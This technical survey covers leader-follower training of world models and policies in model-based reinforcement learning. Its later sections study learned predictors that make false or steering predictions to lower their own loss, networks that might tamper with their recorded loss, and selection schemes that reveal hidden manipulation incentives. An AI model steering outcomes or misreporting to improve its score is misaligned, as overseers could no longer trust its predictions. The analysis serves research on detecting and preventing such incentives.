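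*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes SCORER, a method that sets up a leader-follower game inside a single Q-learning agent. It splits the agent into an encoder, which turns observations into features, and a Q-function, which predicts the return of each action from those features. The Q-function is the leader and learns slowly. It minimises the mean squared Bellman error, which is the average squared difference between its prediction and a target built from the next reward and the next prediction. The encoder is the follower and learns quickly, minimising the variance of that difference. As in the 2020 algorithms, the leader's update has no implicit term.

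The envelope argument suggests why this may do SCORER little harm. A mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their average. At the encoder's best response, the variance is flat in the encoder's parameters, so the implicit term can act only through the average error. A Q-function that can raise or lower all its predictions together will bring that average to zero for a given set of targets, and the implicit term then disappears.

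SCORER's results were good but uneven. On Breakout, in a suite of simplified Atari games, it raised a standard agent's score from about 19 to about 65, while on Asterix the score stayed near 55. In a navigation task with four rooms, 97 per cent of runs with SCORER reached near-perfect performance within a million steps, and no runs without it did. When the leader and follower swapped roles, performance fell well below the standard agent's. Training the encoder on the Q-function's own objective also worked much less well than training it on the variance, although the envelope theorem applies exactly in that case. The theorem can therefore justify a shortcut within a given game, but a designer can't use it to choose which game to set up.

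In the neutral game between model and policy, the players' objectives are neither the same nor opposite, so a change in the follower's reply generally affects the leader. The same is true of a model whose objective is both to fit the data and to lower the policy's return. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the implicit term in this case.

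A leading policy can fail to improve if its gradient ignores how the model responds. Suppose actions A and B give a reward of 1 when they succeed, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, and the model is too simple to distinguish them, so it predicts the same probability of success, q, for both. If the policy picks A with probability p, the best-fitting prediction is q = 0.4 + 0.4p, which is also the real return. When the model is held fixed, the imagined return is q whatever the policy does, so the first-order gradient is zero and the policy never improves. The total derivative, which includes the model's response, is 0.4, so following it correctly makes the policy choose A more often.

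A model with a separate prediction for each action would learn to predict 0.8 and 0.4 under any policy that tries both. Its reply would then not change with the policy, so the implicit term would be zero and the first-order gradient alone would be 0.4. In the neutral game, a leading policy can therefore safely ignore the implicit term if the model can fit the environment well enough that its best fit doesn't depend on the policy.

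When the model leads, the implicit term can also push the model toward false predictions, because it favors updates that move the policy to places that are easy to predict. The false report of a blocked hall moved the delivery robot in this way. Dropping the term from the model's updates removes this effect.

### When several replies are equally good

The derivation assumed a single best response. If several are equally good, the follower's loss may be flat between them, in which case g_yy is zero and the formula cannot be used. The leader also has to assume which of them the follower will choose. Garrido-Merchán calls the solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one if it breaks them against the leader. Fiez and colleagues define the equilibrium by the worst case for the leader, and Rajeswaran and colleagues use the same definition.

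The assumption can change the outcome sharply. In the table game from the introduction, the row player earns 3.5 by flipping a coin, but only 1.5 if the column player breaks the tie the other way. A cautious row player would choose Bottom slightly more often, say 51 per cent of the time. Right is then strictly better for the column player, and the row player earns 3.49.

Between model and policy, the effect of the tie rule depends on who leads.

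| Leader | Worst reply for the leader | Best reply for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | The model with the lowest imagined return, among those that fit equally well | The model with the highest imagined return |
| **Model** | The policy that goes where the model errs most, among those with equal imagined return | The policy that goes where the model errs least |

Assuming the worst therefore makes a leading policy cautious, but it prepares a leading model for a policy that picks the actions where the model is most wrong. Actions A and B illustrate the second case, because the policy is indifferent between them when the model makes a single prediction q for both. Under the favourable reply, the model's loss is zero at q = 0.8, where the policy takes only A, and at q = 0.4, where it takes only B. Under the unfavourable reply, the best q is about 0.61, which gives a loss of 0.086 on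 either action.

Rajeswaran and colleagues use the worst-case rule to explain two common techniques. One is the model ensemble, a set of models trained on the same data. When the policy leads, the ensemble represents the set of best responses, and some algorithms improve the policy against the ensemble's least favourable model. Suppose three models estimate the risky action's chance of success at 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9, and the safe action gives a reward of 0.5. A policy optimised for the average, 0.68, chooses the risky action, while one optimised for the worst case, 0.45, chooses the safe action and can get stuck in the never-risky equilibrium.

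Exact ties would not produce this caution, because models that are all perfectly accurate wherever the policy goes also agree on its imagined return. Ensembles matter because data are limited, and models that fit the same data about equally well can still disagree about what the policy will earn.

The other technique is the exploration bonus, which fits the case where the model leads. A disagreement bonus rewards the policy for visiting states where the members of an ensemble make different predictions, since the model is probably wrong there. Rajeswaran and colleagues interpret this as pushing the policy towards the response that is worst for the model. They interpret bonuses for random actions the same way, though these make the policy's choices more varied without targeting the model's errors.

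A bonus must be small if it is only to break ties. If two routes are worth 10 and 9 in the model, a bonus of more than 1 for the second makes the policy choose it, which is not a best response in the original game. The designer can use the worst-case reading to decide what a bonus should favor, but still has to choose its size.

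## The policy as leader

In the policy-as-leader game (PAL), the policy commits first, and the agent then refits the model to the data that this policy produces. Let M(π) be the model with the smallest prediction error on the states and actions that π visits in the environment. The leader's problem is to

maximise Ĵ(π, M(π)) over π,

where Ĵ(π, M) is the return of π in the model M. The leader's score is still an imagined return, but the model behind it changes whenever the policy does.

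### One round of training

Rajeswaran and colleagues solve this problem approximately with a loop:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what happens.
2. Refit the model closely to these fresh data.
3. Improve the policy slightly inside the refitted model, holding the model fixed.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

On simulated robots with long episodes, the agent collected at most 1,000 real steps per round and kept only the latest 2,500, so data from old policies soon dropped out. It made 100 passes through these data to fit the model, then updated the policy four times, each time using 200 imagined trajectories of up to 500 steps. It used the natural policy gradient, which limits how much each update changes the action probabilities.

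### Why the policy takes small steps

In step 3, the agent uses a model fitted to the old policy's data to judge a new policy. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the damage this can do. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ [Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π)] − |J(π′) − Ĵ(π′)| − |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|.

So the real improvement is at least the imagined improvement minus the model's error about each policy's return. Refitting reduces the error about the old policy. The error about the new one depends on how well the model predicts actions and states that are rare in the data, and a small step keeps these rare. (The bound is pessimistic, because if the model overstates both returns by the same amount, the errors cancel.)

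A small policy update can take the agent far from its data. If the new policy chooses a different action from the old one in 1 per cent of steps, about 63 per cent of 100-step episodes contain at least one new choice, and everything after that choice may be unfamiliar. At 0.1 per cent of steps, the share is about 10 per cent.

Fröhlich and colleagues also propose a method to remove the model's error about the old policy. It replays recorded transitions and uses the learned model only to predict how the next state would change if the state or action changed. When the policy repeats the recorded actions, the method reproduces the recorded trajectory, however poor the model is. The method still relies on the model to predict the effect of a new action.

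### Methods of this shape, old and new

Roboticists used this approach before it was named PAL. Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, fitted simple linear models around a robot's recent trajectories, used them to improve the robot's controllers, and then collected new trajectories. They capped the KL divergence between the old and new trajectory distributions because large changes would quickly take the robot into unstable, high-cost states. They then trained a neural network to imitate the controllers.

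Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, also fit a local model to the current policy's data, search for a better policy nearby and train the main policy to imitate it. They prove a bound on how much the search gains. Rewritten for rewards, the real improvement is at least

Δ(α) − O(γδ/(1 − γ) + γα/(1 − γ)²).

Here α limits how far the action probabilities may move, Δ(α) is the best real improvement available within that limit, and δ is the model's average error on the current policy's data. The O(…) leaves out constant factors. Shrinking α reduces the penalty but also reduces Δ(α). If α is very small, the available gain may be smaller than the loss caused by the model's error, so a step can be too small as well as too large. The bound guarantees an improvement only if some nearby policy is much better than the current one.

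The same loop is now common in robot learning. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes several recent methods that refine the model with the policy's own real trials. In one of these, *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts what a robot's cameras will see. In each of two rounds, they ran the policy 50 times per type of task, refitted the model, generated 500 imagined trials per task and trained the policy on the successful trials, real and imagined. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and they credit 11.6 points to the imagined trials.

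Guo and colleagues also show how the choice of data can make a model optimistic. They tested the model on 50 clips in which the robot touched or moved something, 20 of which ended in failure. After training on expert demonstrations, which contain few failures, the model predicted success in 11 of those 20. After they added the policy's own trials, it did so in only one. In an example of such an error from *Rollback* (2026), the model leaves a block standing when it should topple, and a search for good behaviour can find that error and count it as a success.

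These methods follow PAL only loosely. Guo and colleagues keep all earlier data and train the policy for 2,000 steps in each round. *WoVR* (2026) trains the policy for a whole stage before refitting the model.

### When the model can fit whatever the policy visits

Suppose the model is flexible enough to match the environment exactly on every state and action that a policy visits, whichever policy it is. After refitting, its loss is zero, so P̂ = P wherever π goes. The policy starts from the same states in the model and in the environment, chooses actions with the same probabilities and reaches the next states with the same probabilities. Repeating this argument at each step shows that every trajectory is equally likely in both. Therefore

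Ĵ(π, M(π)) = J(π) for every π.

The leader's imagined return is then the real return, so an exact leader maximises real return. The model may be badly wrong about states that π never reaches, but these errors don't affect π's score.

The result holds approximately when the model and the optimization have small errors. If the refitted model's predicted return is off by at most b for every policy, and the leader's predicted return is within ε of the best available, then the leader's real return is within ε + 2b of the best. The error b counts twice because the model may underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the leader's.

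This bound has no transfer error, because the leader evaluates the best policy in a model refitted to that policy's data. Rajeswaran and colleagues say that their theorem about equilibria also applies to PAL solutions. But that theorem assumes that no other policy does much better in the same fixed model, which need not be true of a PAL solution. When the model is flexible enough, the argument above gives a stronger guarantee without this assumption.

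However, the leader has to know how the model would change under policies the agent has never run. In the safe-or-risky game, the leader's score is 0.5 + 0.3p, where p is the probability of the risky action, so an exact leader chooses p = 1. But an agent that has never taken the risky action and predicts a success rate of 0.3 for it has a first-order gradient of −0.2, so it keeps playing safe. An exact leader escapes this never-risky equilibrium only because it is defined as having information that the agent lacks.

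### What the implicit term needs

When the policy leads, its gradient needs the implicit term only if the model's best fit depends on the policy. If the model is flexible enough and the policy tries every action, the term is zero and the loop follows the gradient of real return without it.

To calculate the term for a less flexible model, the agent has to estimate how the gradient of the model's loss would change if the policy visited slightly different parts of the environment. It can't do this with trajectories simulated by the model, because the change depends on where the model's predictions are wrong. It can use real trajectories, giving more weight to those that the new policy would make more likely. This is an ordinary policy-gradient calculation with the gradient of the model's loss in place of the reward, and the estimate is noisy, as policy-gradient estimates usually are.

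Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, studied the parallel problem for a policy that learns from a critic. If the critic has a separate entry for every state and action, and its loss is weighted by the current policy's visitation distribution, the leader's total derivative is exactly the gradient of real return. But computing this derivative from a stored batch of samples treats the batch as fixed, so it omits the effect of policy changes on which states are visited. On standard control tasks, the Stackelberg update with this omission did about as well as ordinary actor-critic. Another version estimated the missing part of the gradient by training a second critic with the first critic's errors as rewards, and it learned from fewer real steps on every task.

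### When the model is too coarse

The guarantee for an exact leader fails if the model can't represent a difference that matters. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in each round. Action B succeeds with probability 0.9 and gives a reward of 1 when it does, while action C succeeds with probability 0.1 and gives a reward of 3. The agent knows the rewards, but its model uses a single success rate, q, for both actions.

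If the policy takes C a fraction c of the time, the best-fitting rate is the overall share of successes, q = 0.9(1 − c) + 0.1c = 0.9 − 0.8c. The average payment for a success is (1 − c) + 3c = 1 + 2c. Therefore:

- imagined return after refitting = (1 + 2c)(0.9 − 0.8c)
- real return = 0.9(1 − c) + 0.3c = 0.9 − 0.6c

The best policy never takes C. An exact leader maximises the imagined return, whose derivative is 1 − 3.2c, so it chooses c = 0.3125. A first-order leader holds q fixed, so the derivative of its imagined return is 2q. This is always positive, so c rises to 1.

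| | Share of C | Fitted success rate | Imagined return | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best policy** | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Exact leader** | 0.3125 | 0.65 | 1.056 | 0.7125 |
| **First-order leader** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The exact leader's imagined return is higher than any policy can really earn, even though the model's payoff is neutral and q is the most accurate single rate for the data. The overestimate arises when the policy mixes actions, because the model multiplies the average payment by the average success rate and so applies some of B's reliability to C's high payment. The gap between imagined and real return is 1.6c(1 − c), so it disappears if the policy always takes the same action. The exact leader gives up some real return to create this gap. A model fitted only for accuracy can therefore overestimate the policy's return if the policy determines the data.

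The first-order leader has no such incentive, because it ignores its effect on the fit. Its final model predicts the policy's return perfectly and has zero loss on the action it takes, so it passes the tests of accuracy and return gap. But the policy earns only 0.3, less than half of what the exact leader earns. In this example, removing the incentive to choose flattering data lowers the agent's return by 0.4125 per round.

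Smaller steps would only slow the decline. Moving from c = 0 to any positive c raises the imagined return in the old model by 1.8c but lowers the real return by 0.6c. The model's error about the new policy is 2.4c, which exceeds the imagined gain at every step size.

Checking progress in the refitted model doesn't reliably help either. Levine and Abbeel adjust their step size by comparing the predicted improvement with an estimate of the actual improvement, computed from the newly fitted dynamics. In the example, a step from c = 0 to c = 0.1 raises the imagined return from 0.9 to 1.08 under the old model and to 0.984 under the refitted one. The real return falls to 0.84, which would be visible in the recorded rewards.

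The implicit term here is −0.8(1 + 2c), where −0.8 is the difference between the real success rates of C and B. A model with one rate for both actions contains no information about that difference. The agent could find it by counting successes separately for each action, but it could also use those counts to fit two rates, which would remove the problem. In a larger task, the agent may not know which distinctions its model is missing.

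Coarse models of this kind are not unusual. Levine and Abbeel's linear models average over abrupt changes, such as a robot arm making contact with an object, weighting each side by how much of the data falls there. Levine and Abbeel present this as an advantage because it turns an abrupt change into a smooth one that is easier to optimise. The averaging also makes the fitted model depend on how often the policy makes contact.

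The first-order leader's resting point is what economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) defines this as a point where the policy is optimal in the model, and the model fits the policy's own long-run data as well as the model's limited form allows. In the example, c = 1 is the only such equilibrium, because C looks three times as good as B at any shared success rate. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) proves that such an equilibrium exists in a broad class of decision problems.

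*Performative Prediction* (2020) draws a similar distinction for predictions that change the data they are about. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brings about would leave it unchanged, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once the data have shifted. When the shift is a best response, stable points correspond to Nash equilibria and optimal points to Stackelberg equilibria, according to *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022). The first-order leader also stops at a Nash point. But a performatively optimal model has the lowest loss on the actual shifted data, whereas the exact PAL leader has only the highest imagined return.

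An exact leader can therefore do worse than a first-order one. Suppose B succeeds half the time and gives a reward of 1, while C succeeds 90 per cent of the time and gives a reward of 0.5. The real returns are 0.5 for B and 0.45 for C. At any shared success rate, B's predicted return is twice C's, so the first-order leader always chooses B and earns 0.5, the highest possible return. The exact leader chooses C 37.5 per cent of the time because this raises the fitted success rate. The model's predicted return is then 0.528, but the real return is 0.481.

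## The model as leader

In the model-as-leader game (MAL), the model commits first, and the agent then optimises the policy inside it. Let π(P̂) be the policy with the highest imagined return in the model P̂. The leader's problem is to

minimise the prediction error of P̂ over the states and actions that π(P̂) visits in the environment.

The payoff is still neutral, but the model now affects its own error both by making predictions and by determining, through the policy, which of them are tested against data.

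Rajeswaran and colleagues again solve the problem approximately with a loop:

1. Optimise the policy in the current model until it is close to a best response.
2. Run this policy in the environment and record what happens.
3. Improve the model slightly, using the new data.
4. Return to step 1 with the new model.

The policy now learns faster than the model. The practical algorithm replaces the small update in step 3 with a few passes of training on all the data collected so far. By round 50 the newest batch is only 2 per cent of that data, so the fitted model changes little from one round to the next.

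Control engineers had long tested their controllers and, when one did badly, collected more data and refitted the model. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee.

### Why the agent keeps its old data

The obvious alternative is to collect data once, for example by watching an expert, then fit a model and optimise a policy in it. Ross and Bagnell show that how well the resulting policy performs depends on how well the data cover the states visited by both the best policy and the learned one. A designer can try to collect data near good behaviour, but nobody knows in advance which states the learned policy will visit. Model exploitation tends to draw it away from the data.

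Their algorithm therefore draws half of each round's data from a fixed source of exploration, such as the expert, and half from the current policy. It then refits the model to everything collected so far. Rewritten for rewards, the guarantee is

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ planning error + cH × (fitting error + regret), with H = γR/(1 − γ)².

Here π is the best policy found in any round, π\* is the policy it competes with, and R is the range of the rewards. The coverage ratio c is the maximum, over all state-action pairs, of how often π\* visits the pair divided by how often the pair appears in the exploration data. Fitting error is the lowest average error that any single available model achieves on the pooled data. Regret is how much worse the agent's successive models did than that single model, when each was tested on the batch collected after it was fitted. The bound no longer includes the learned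 policy's coverage because the data each policy collects are used to test the model in which it was optimised.

Regret shrinks because pooling keeps each refit small. Let Mₙ be the model used in round n, fitted to the earlier rounds, and let Lₙ be the loss on round n's data. A standard induction shows that if the agent could use Mₙ₊₁ in round n, its total loss would be no higher than that of any single model. So the total regret is at most

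Σ [Lₙ(Mₙ) − Lₙ(Mₙ₊₁)],

which is what the agent would gain by having each batch one round early. Batch n makes up one n-th of the pool, so if the loss is smooth and curved enough, this gain is at most C/n for some constant C. Over N rounds the gains add up to at most C(1 + ln N). The average regret is then at most 0.056C after 100 rounds, and it keeps falling towards zero. (Theorists call this rule follow-the-leader, but there the "leader" is the model that fits the past best, not the player who moves first.) The argument needs a convex loss, which linear models have and neural networks generally do not.

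An example from *Performative Prediction* shows what can go wrong without pooling. A forecaster picks a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise. If the forecaster refits only to the latest outcome, the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0, with a squared error of 1 every time. If the forecaster instead averages all past outcomes, the forecasts settle near 0.5 and the squared error near 0.25. No fixed forecast would have done better on those outcomes.

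Ross and Bagnell stress that their algorithm is guaranteed to find a good policy only if some available model fits the pooled data well. The coarse model with one success rate for actions B and C, which produced a bad policy when the policy led, does not meet this condition. Suppose the exploration data come from the best policy, which always takes B, while the optimised policy always takes C. Half the pooled data then come from B, with a success rate of 0.9, and half from C, with a rate of 0.1. The fitted rate is 0.5, and C still looks three times as good as B, so pooling does not correct the policy. But the model's KL divergence from the truth is now 0.37, whereas the first-order leader in PAL reached the same bad policy with a loss of zero. A developer who checked the two halves of the data separately would find the problem.

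The even split also matters because, if exploration data are only a small part of the pool, a limited model can fit them poorly in order to fit the current policy's data better. Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. An earlier method that used expert demonstrations only in the first round improved at first and then levelled off. Their method did well at hovering and at a circling manoeuvre with all three sources of exploration data they tried. Fitting the model once did well with only one of the three sources in each hovering task.

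### The gain from predictable outcomes

Slow updates with pooled data only approximate the leader's problem. An exact solution would also account for how the policy responds to each change in the model, which creates an incentive for false predictions.

The model's log loss, the average of −log P̂ over observed outcomes, splits into two parts:

−Σ P log P̂ = Σ P log(P/P̂) − Σ P log P.

The first part is the KL divergence. The second is the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are even to someone who knows the true probabilities. On a fixed dataset the entropy is constant, so it makes no difference. But when the model leads, the entropy depends on which states the policy visits, and the policy depends on the model.

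In the safe-or-risky game, the safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the risky one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. The exact leader has the following options, with losses in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Predicted chance of success, q | Action taken | Log loss | KL divergence | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | Risky | 0.50 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **0.6** | Risky | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
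| **Below 0.5** | Safe | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the model predicts honestly, the policy chooses the risky action, whose outcomes no model can predict with an average log loss below 0.50. Any q below 0.5 makes the policy avoid that action, and the model then only has to predict outcomes that are certain. A leader scored by log loss therefore chooses a false prediction, and the agent loses 0.3 per round. Squared error creates the same incentive, because even a perfect forecast of the risky action has an average squared error of 0.16.

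Under KL divergence alone, q = 0.8 and any q below 0.5 tie at zero. If the best available model of the risky action still had even a small divergence, the false prediction would again score better, as it did for the delivery robot. The agent also cannot compute the divergence directly, because it records outcomes and not their true probabilities, but it can compute the log loss.

An exact leading model tends towards caution about whatever is hard to predict. It can keep the policy away from an unpredictable place by understating the rewards there, which adds nothing to its measured error because the policy collects no data there. Overstating the rewards of a predictable place also works, but the policy then goes there and the error shows up in the data. With B and C, by contrast, an exact leading policy produced optimism, although the model's payoff was neutral in both cases.

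Under log loss, a small amount of forced exploration does not make the accurate prediction optimal. If the policy must take each action at least five per cent of the time, the loss is 0.05 × 0.69 = 0.035 for q just under 0.5 and 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 for the accurate q = 0.8. The false prediction would have the lower loss until the policy had to take each action about 42 per cent of the time. Under KL divergence, five per cent is enough to break the tie in favour of the accurate prediction, because q = 0.8 has no loss and q just under 0.5 has a loss of about 0.01.

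It would therefore be useful to score the model by its divergence from the truth, without the entropy. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) study this problem for forecasts that affect what they forecast, in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. One possible solution is to make forecasts conditional, as a model of the environment already does when it predicts the next state given a state and an action. Once the state and action are fixed, the outcome no longer depends on the model, so a correct forecast always exists. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules, which reward honesty when forecasts have no influence, still fail in general to elicit the correct forecast.

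They propose to score forecasts by an unbiased estimate of the divergence. If y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes of the risky action (1 for success and 0 for failure), then (q − y₁)(q − y₂) averages to (q − 0.8)², with no term for the randomness. Getting two independent outcomes is easy in a game with one state, but much harder for a robot that cannot return to exactly the same state and try again. Their other remedy scores forecasts by how well the resulting decision turns out, which would favour q = 0.8 here because it earns more.

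Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about every condition that can occur once the forecast is made, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the other conditions. In the safe-or-risky game, the false prediction q = 0.3 is observationally correct but counterfactually wrong. Estimating the divergence removes the reward for steering, but it doesn't correct such a prediction without some exploration.

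### What the first-order rule changes

The loop of Rajeswaran and colleagues leaves out the implicit term, so the model's update treats the policy as fixed. In the safe-or-risky game, the derivative of the loss with respect to q is then

p(q − 0.8) / (q(1 − q)),

where p is the probability of the risky action. Starting from q = 0.6, the policy takes the risky action, so p = 1 and the updates raise q to 0.8. With enough data it stays there. The lower loss below 0.5 has no effect on the updates, because the derivative contains no term for how p changes with q. It also makes no difference whether the designer uses log loss or KL divergence, since their derivatives are the same when the policy is fixed.

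When q starts at 0.3, p = 0 and the derivative is zero, so the agent stays in the never-risky equilibrium. The exact leader would also have reached this equilibrium, but here the agent stays because it lacks data on the risky action.

If a small part of the pooled data came from exploration that included the risky action, the first-order rule would move q from 0.3 to 0.8, but the exact leader under log loss would be unaffected, as the five per cent calculation showed. Drawing half the data from exploration, as Ross and Bagnell do, therefore solves the first-order rule's problem, provided the exploration includes the actions that matter.

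Their use of regret also leaves out the reward for steering. In the January 2023 forum post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson make the general point that regret compares a forecaster with rivals on the outcomes that actually occurred, not on those the rivals' forecasts would have brought about. A forecaster therefore gets no credit for making the world easier to predict. They prove that, under this definition, average regret vanishes exactly when average prediction error does.

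### Stable and optimal predictors

Solving the leading model's problem exactly gives what *Performative Prediction* calls an optimal predictor, while the first-order rule stops at a stable one. These terms fit a leading model better than a leading policy, because a leading model's objective is its actual loss on the data it brings about.

In a numerical version of the paper's main example, a feature x is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the forecaster predicts that an event has probability 0.5 + θx. The forecast influences the event, whose true probability is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx. Repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.25. At that value, the forecast for x = 1 matches the true probability of 0.75, and the squared error is 0.1875. The error is lowest at θ = 1/3, where it falls to 0.183 even though the forecast for x = 1 is 0.83 and the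 true probability is only 0.77. The exaggerated forecast lowers the error because it moves the true probability further from 0.5, which makes the event easier to predict.

The two predictors are close together here, and the paper proves that they are also close in a wider range of cases. Suppose that changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, that the loss has curvature of at least γ, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β. If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point. If the loss also changes by at most L per unit shift in the data, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one.

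A leading model easily breaks the first assumption. When q falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the policy switches from always risky to never risky, so a tiny change in the parameters replaces all the data. No finite ε satisfies the assumption across this jump. The stable point at the true probability, q = 0.8, has a log loss 0.50 above the optimum. A policy that shifted its action probabilities gradually would come closer to meeting the assumption.

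*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, apart from extreme forecasts that rule some outcome out. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. These forecasts change the outcomes directly, as in the example with θ, whereas a model of the environment changes only which states and actions come up, so its errors can go undetected in states and actions the policy avoids.

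*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding models that operate well on the distributions they induce. The model that leads the policy to avoid the risky action meets that standard perfectly, so the standard is not enough on its own when predictions are meant to guide a policy.

### How the incentive can return

Ordinary training leaves out the implicit term by default. In the 2019 essay *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski explains why supervised learning usually does not reward a network for manipulating its own data. Suppose a worse answer to one question would make a later question easier. The gradient on the first question penalises the worse answer. The gradient on the later question reinforces whatever produced the good answer there, not whatever made the question easy. The parts of the network responsible for the manipulation are therefore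 penalised, while other parts are reinforced. Demski offers this as a rough intuition and notes that it can fail if the same parts both manipulate the data and answer the later question.

Only half of this argument applies when the model is the leader. A false prediction about an action the policy never takes carries no penalty, so the gradient neither reinforces nor corrects it.

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objected that a network could learn to pursue low loss as a goal. A capable enough network might then tamper with the recorded answer to the current question, and Demski's argument does not rule this out. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because a goal defined by a location in the computer's memory is much more complicated than the goals that training would probably find first. Demski agreed that a full account should include the possibility.

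Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when the incentive reappears. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if it is present but not revealed.

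In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number has no variance at the next step. Predicting above 0.5 therefore adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and lowers the error later. Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost always kept predicting zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to predict above 0.5, although the loss function had not changed.

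The same could happen to a team that tunes its models by their loss on fresh data. If 20 agents start the safe-or-risky game without records and always follow their current estimates, about five would get stuck playing safe. The models of those five would have a log loss of zero and the others about 0.50, so each round of selection would replace four of the models with higher loss with copies of the stuck agents' models. After four rounds, all 20 agents would be stuck.

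Treutlein and Hudson note that, even without an outer loop, training the predictor with policy gradients or Q-learning would bring the incentive back, because both treat its whole score as a reward, including the part that comes from its influence. Krueger and colleagues found a failure even in a Q-learner set to maximise only its immediate reward. In a game against its own previous action, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, although defecting always gave a higher immediate reward. Its current action was correlated with its previous one, so cooperating appeared to bring more reward.

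Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's manipulation benefits the next. In their simple tests, this reduced the bad behaviour to near the normal level, with some exceptions. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had raised accuracy faster but had also changed users' interests faster and more. In the safe-or-risky game, a related precaution would be to score each model on data collected by other agents' policies. A stuck model has a log loss of at least 0.69 on outcomes of the risky action, so selection would favour accurate models.

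The strictest proposal is to cut the feedback altogether. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that answers questions about the world, and they want its training to be "consequence-invariant". The training objective and updates may depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions. The predictor's deployed outputs must not generate training data, and the results of those outputs must not influence which predictor the developers select. Bengio and colleagues argue that such training gives a predictor no direct incentive to steer events.

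MAL cannot satisfy this condition even with first-order updates, because the policy optimised in each model collects the next model's data. Offline learning can satisfy it, but gives up the correction from new data that Ross and Bagnell's guarantee relies on. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model was not rewarded for steering anything, but the policy still exploited its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes due to lack of data, which are the mistakes that a policy trained inside a model is most likely to find.

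## Experiments comparing the two orders of play

The guarantees for both orders of play depend on assumptions that neural networks rarely meet, so only experiments can show which order works better in practice. The most direct comparison is still the one Rajeswaran and colleagues ran in 2020, when they introduced PAL and MAL.

### Fast and slow learners

The experiments used four simulated tasks. In DClaw-Turn, a three-fingered claw turns a tap to a given angle, and in DKitty-Orient, a four-legged robot turns to face a given direction. In the other two, an arm with seven joints reaches for a point in space, and a dexterous hand rotates a pen until it points the right way. The goal changes at random in every episode. Each algorithm used neural networks, an ensemble of models and the natural policy gradient, and was run with five random seeds.

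Besides PAL and MAL, the experiments included two methods without a leader. With simultaneous gradient steps, each learner makes a small improvement while treating the other as fixed. With simultaneous best responses, each learner optimises fully against the other's previous choice. The four methods differ in which learner changes quickly.

| | Policy changes slowly | Policy changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
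| **Model changes slowly** | Simultaneous gradient steps: nearly 100 per cent success in the end, but slow and erratic | MAL: steady improvement |
| **Model changes quickly** | PAL: steady improvement, fastest of the four | Simultaneous best responses: no consistent progress |

When the model and the policy both change slowly, the agent gets little benefit from each batch of real data. When both change quickly, the new policy suits the old model and the new model fits the old policy's data, so the two don't suit each other.

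These results are good evidence for pairing a fast learner with a slow one. They are less informative about the value of commitment, because neither PAL's leader nor MAL's followed the total derivative of its objective.

PAL's lead over MAL is harder to interpret, because the standard settings differ in much more than the order of play.

| | PAL | MAL |
|---|---|---|
| **Real steps before training starts** | 2,500 | 5,000 |
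| **Real steps per round** | 5 episodes, at most 1,000 steps | 20 episodes, at most 3,000 steps |
| **Data kept** | latest 2,500 steps | everything |
| **Passes through the data per round** | 100 | 10 |
| **Policy updates per round** | 4 | 25 |

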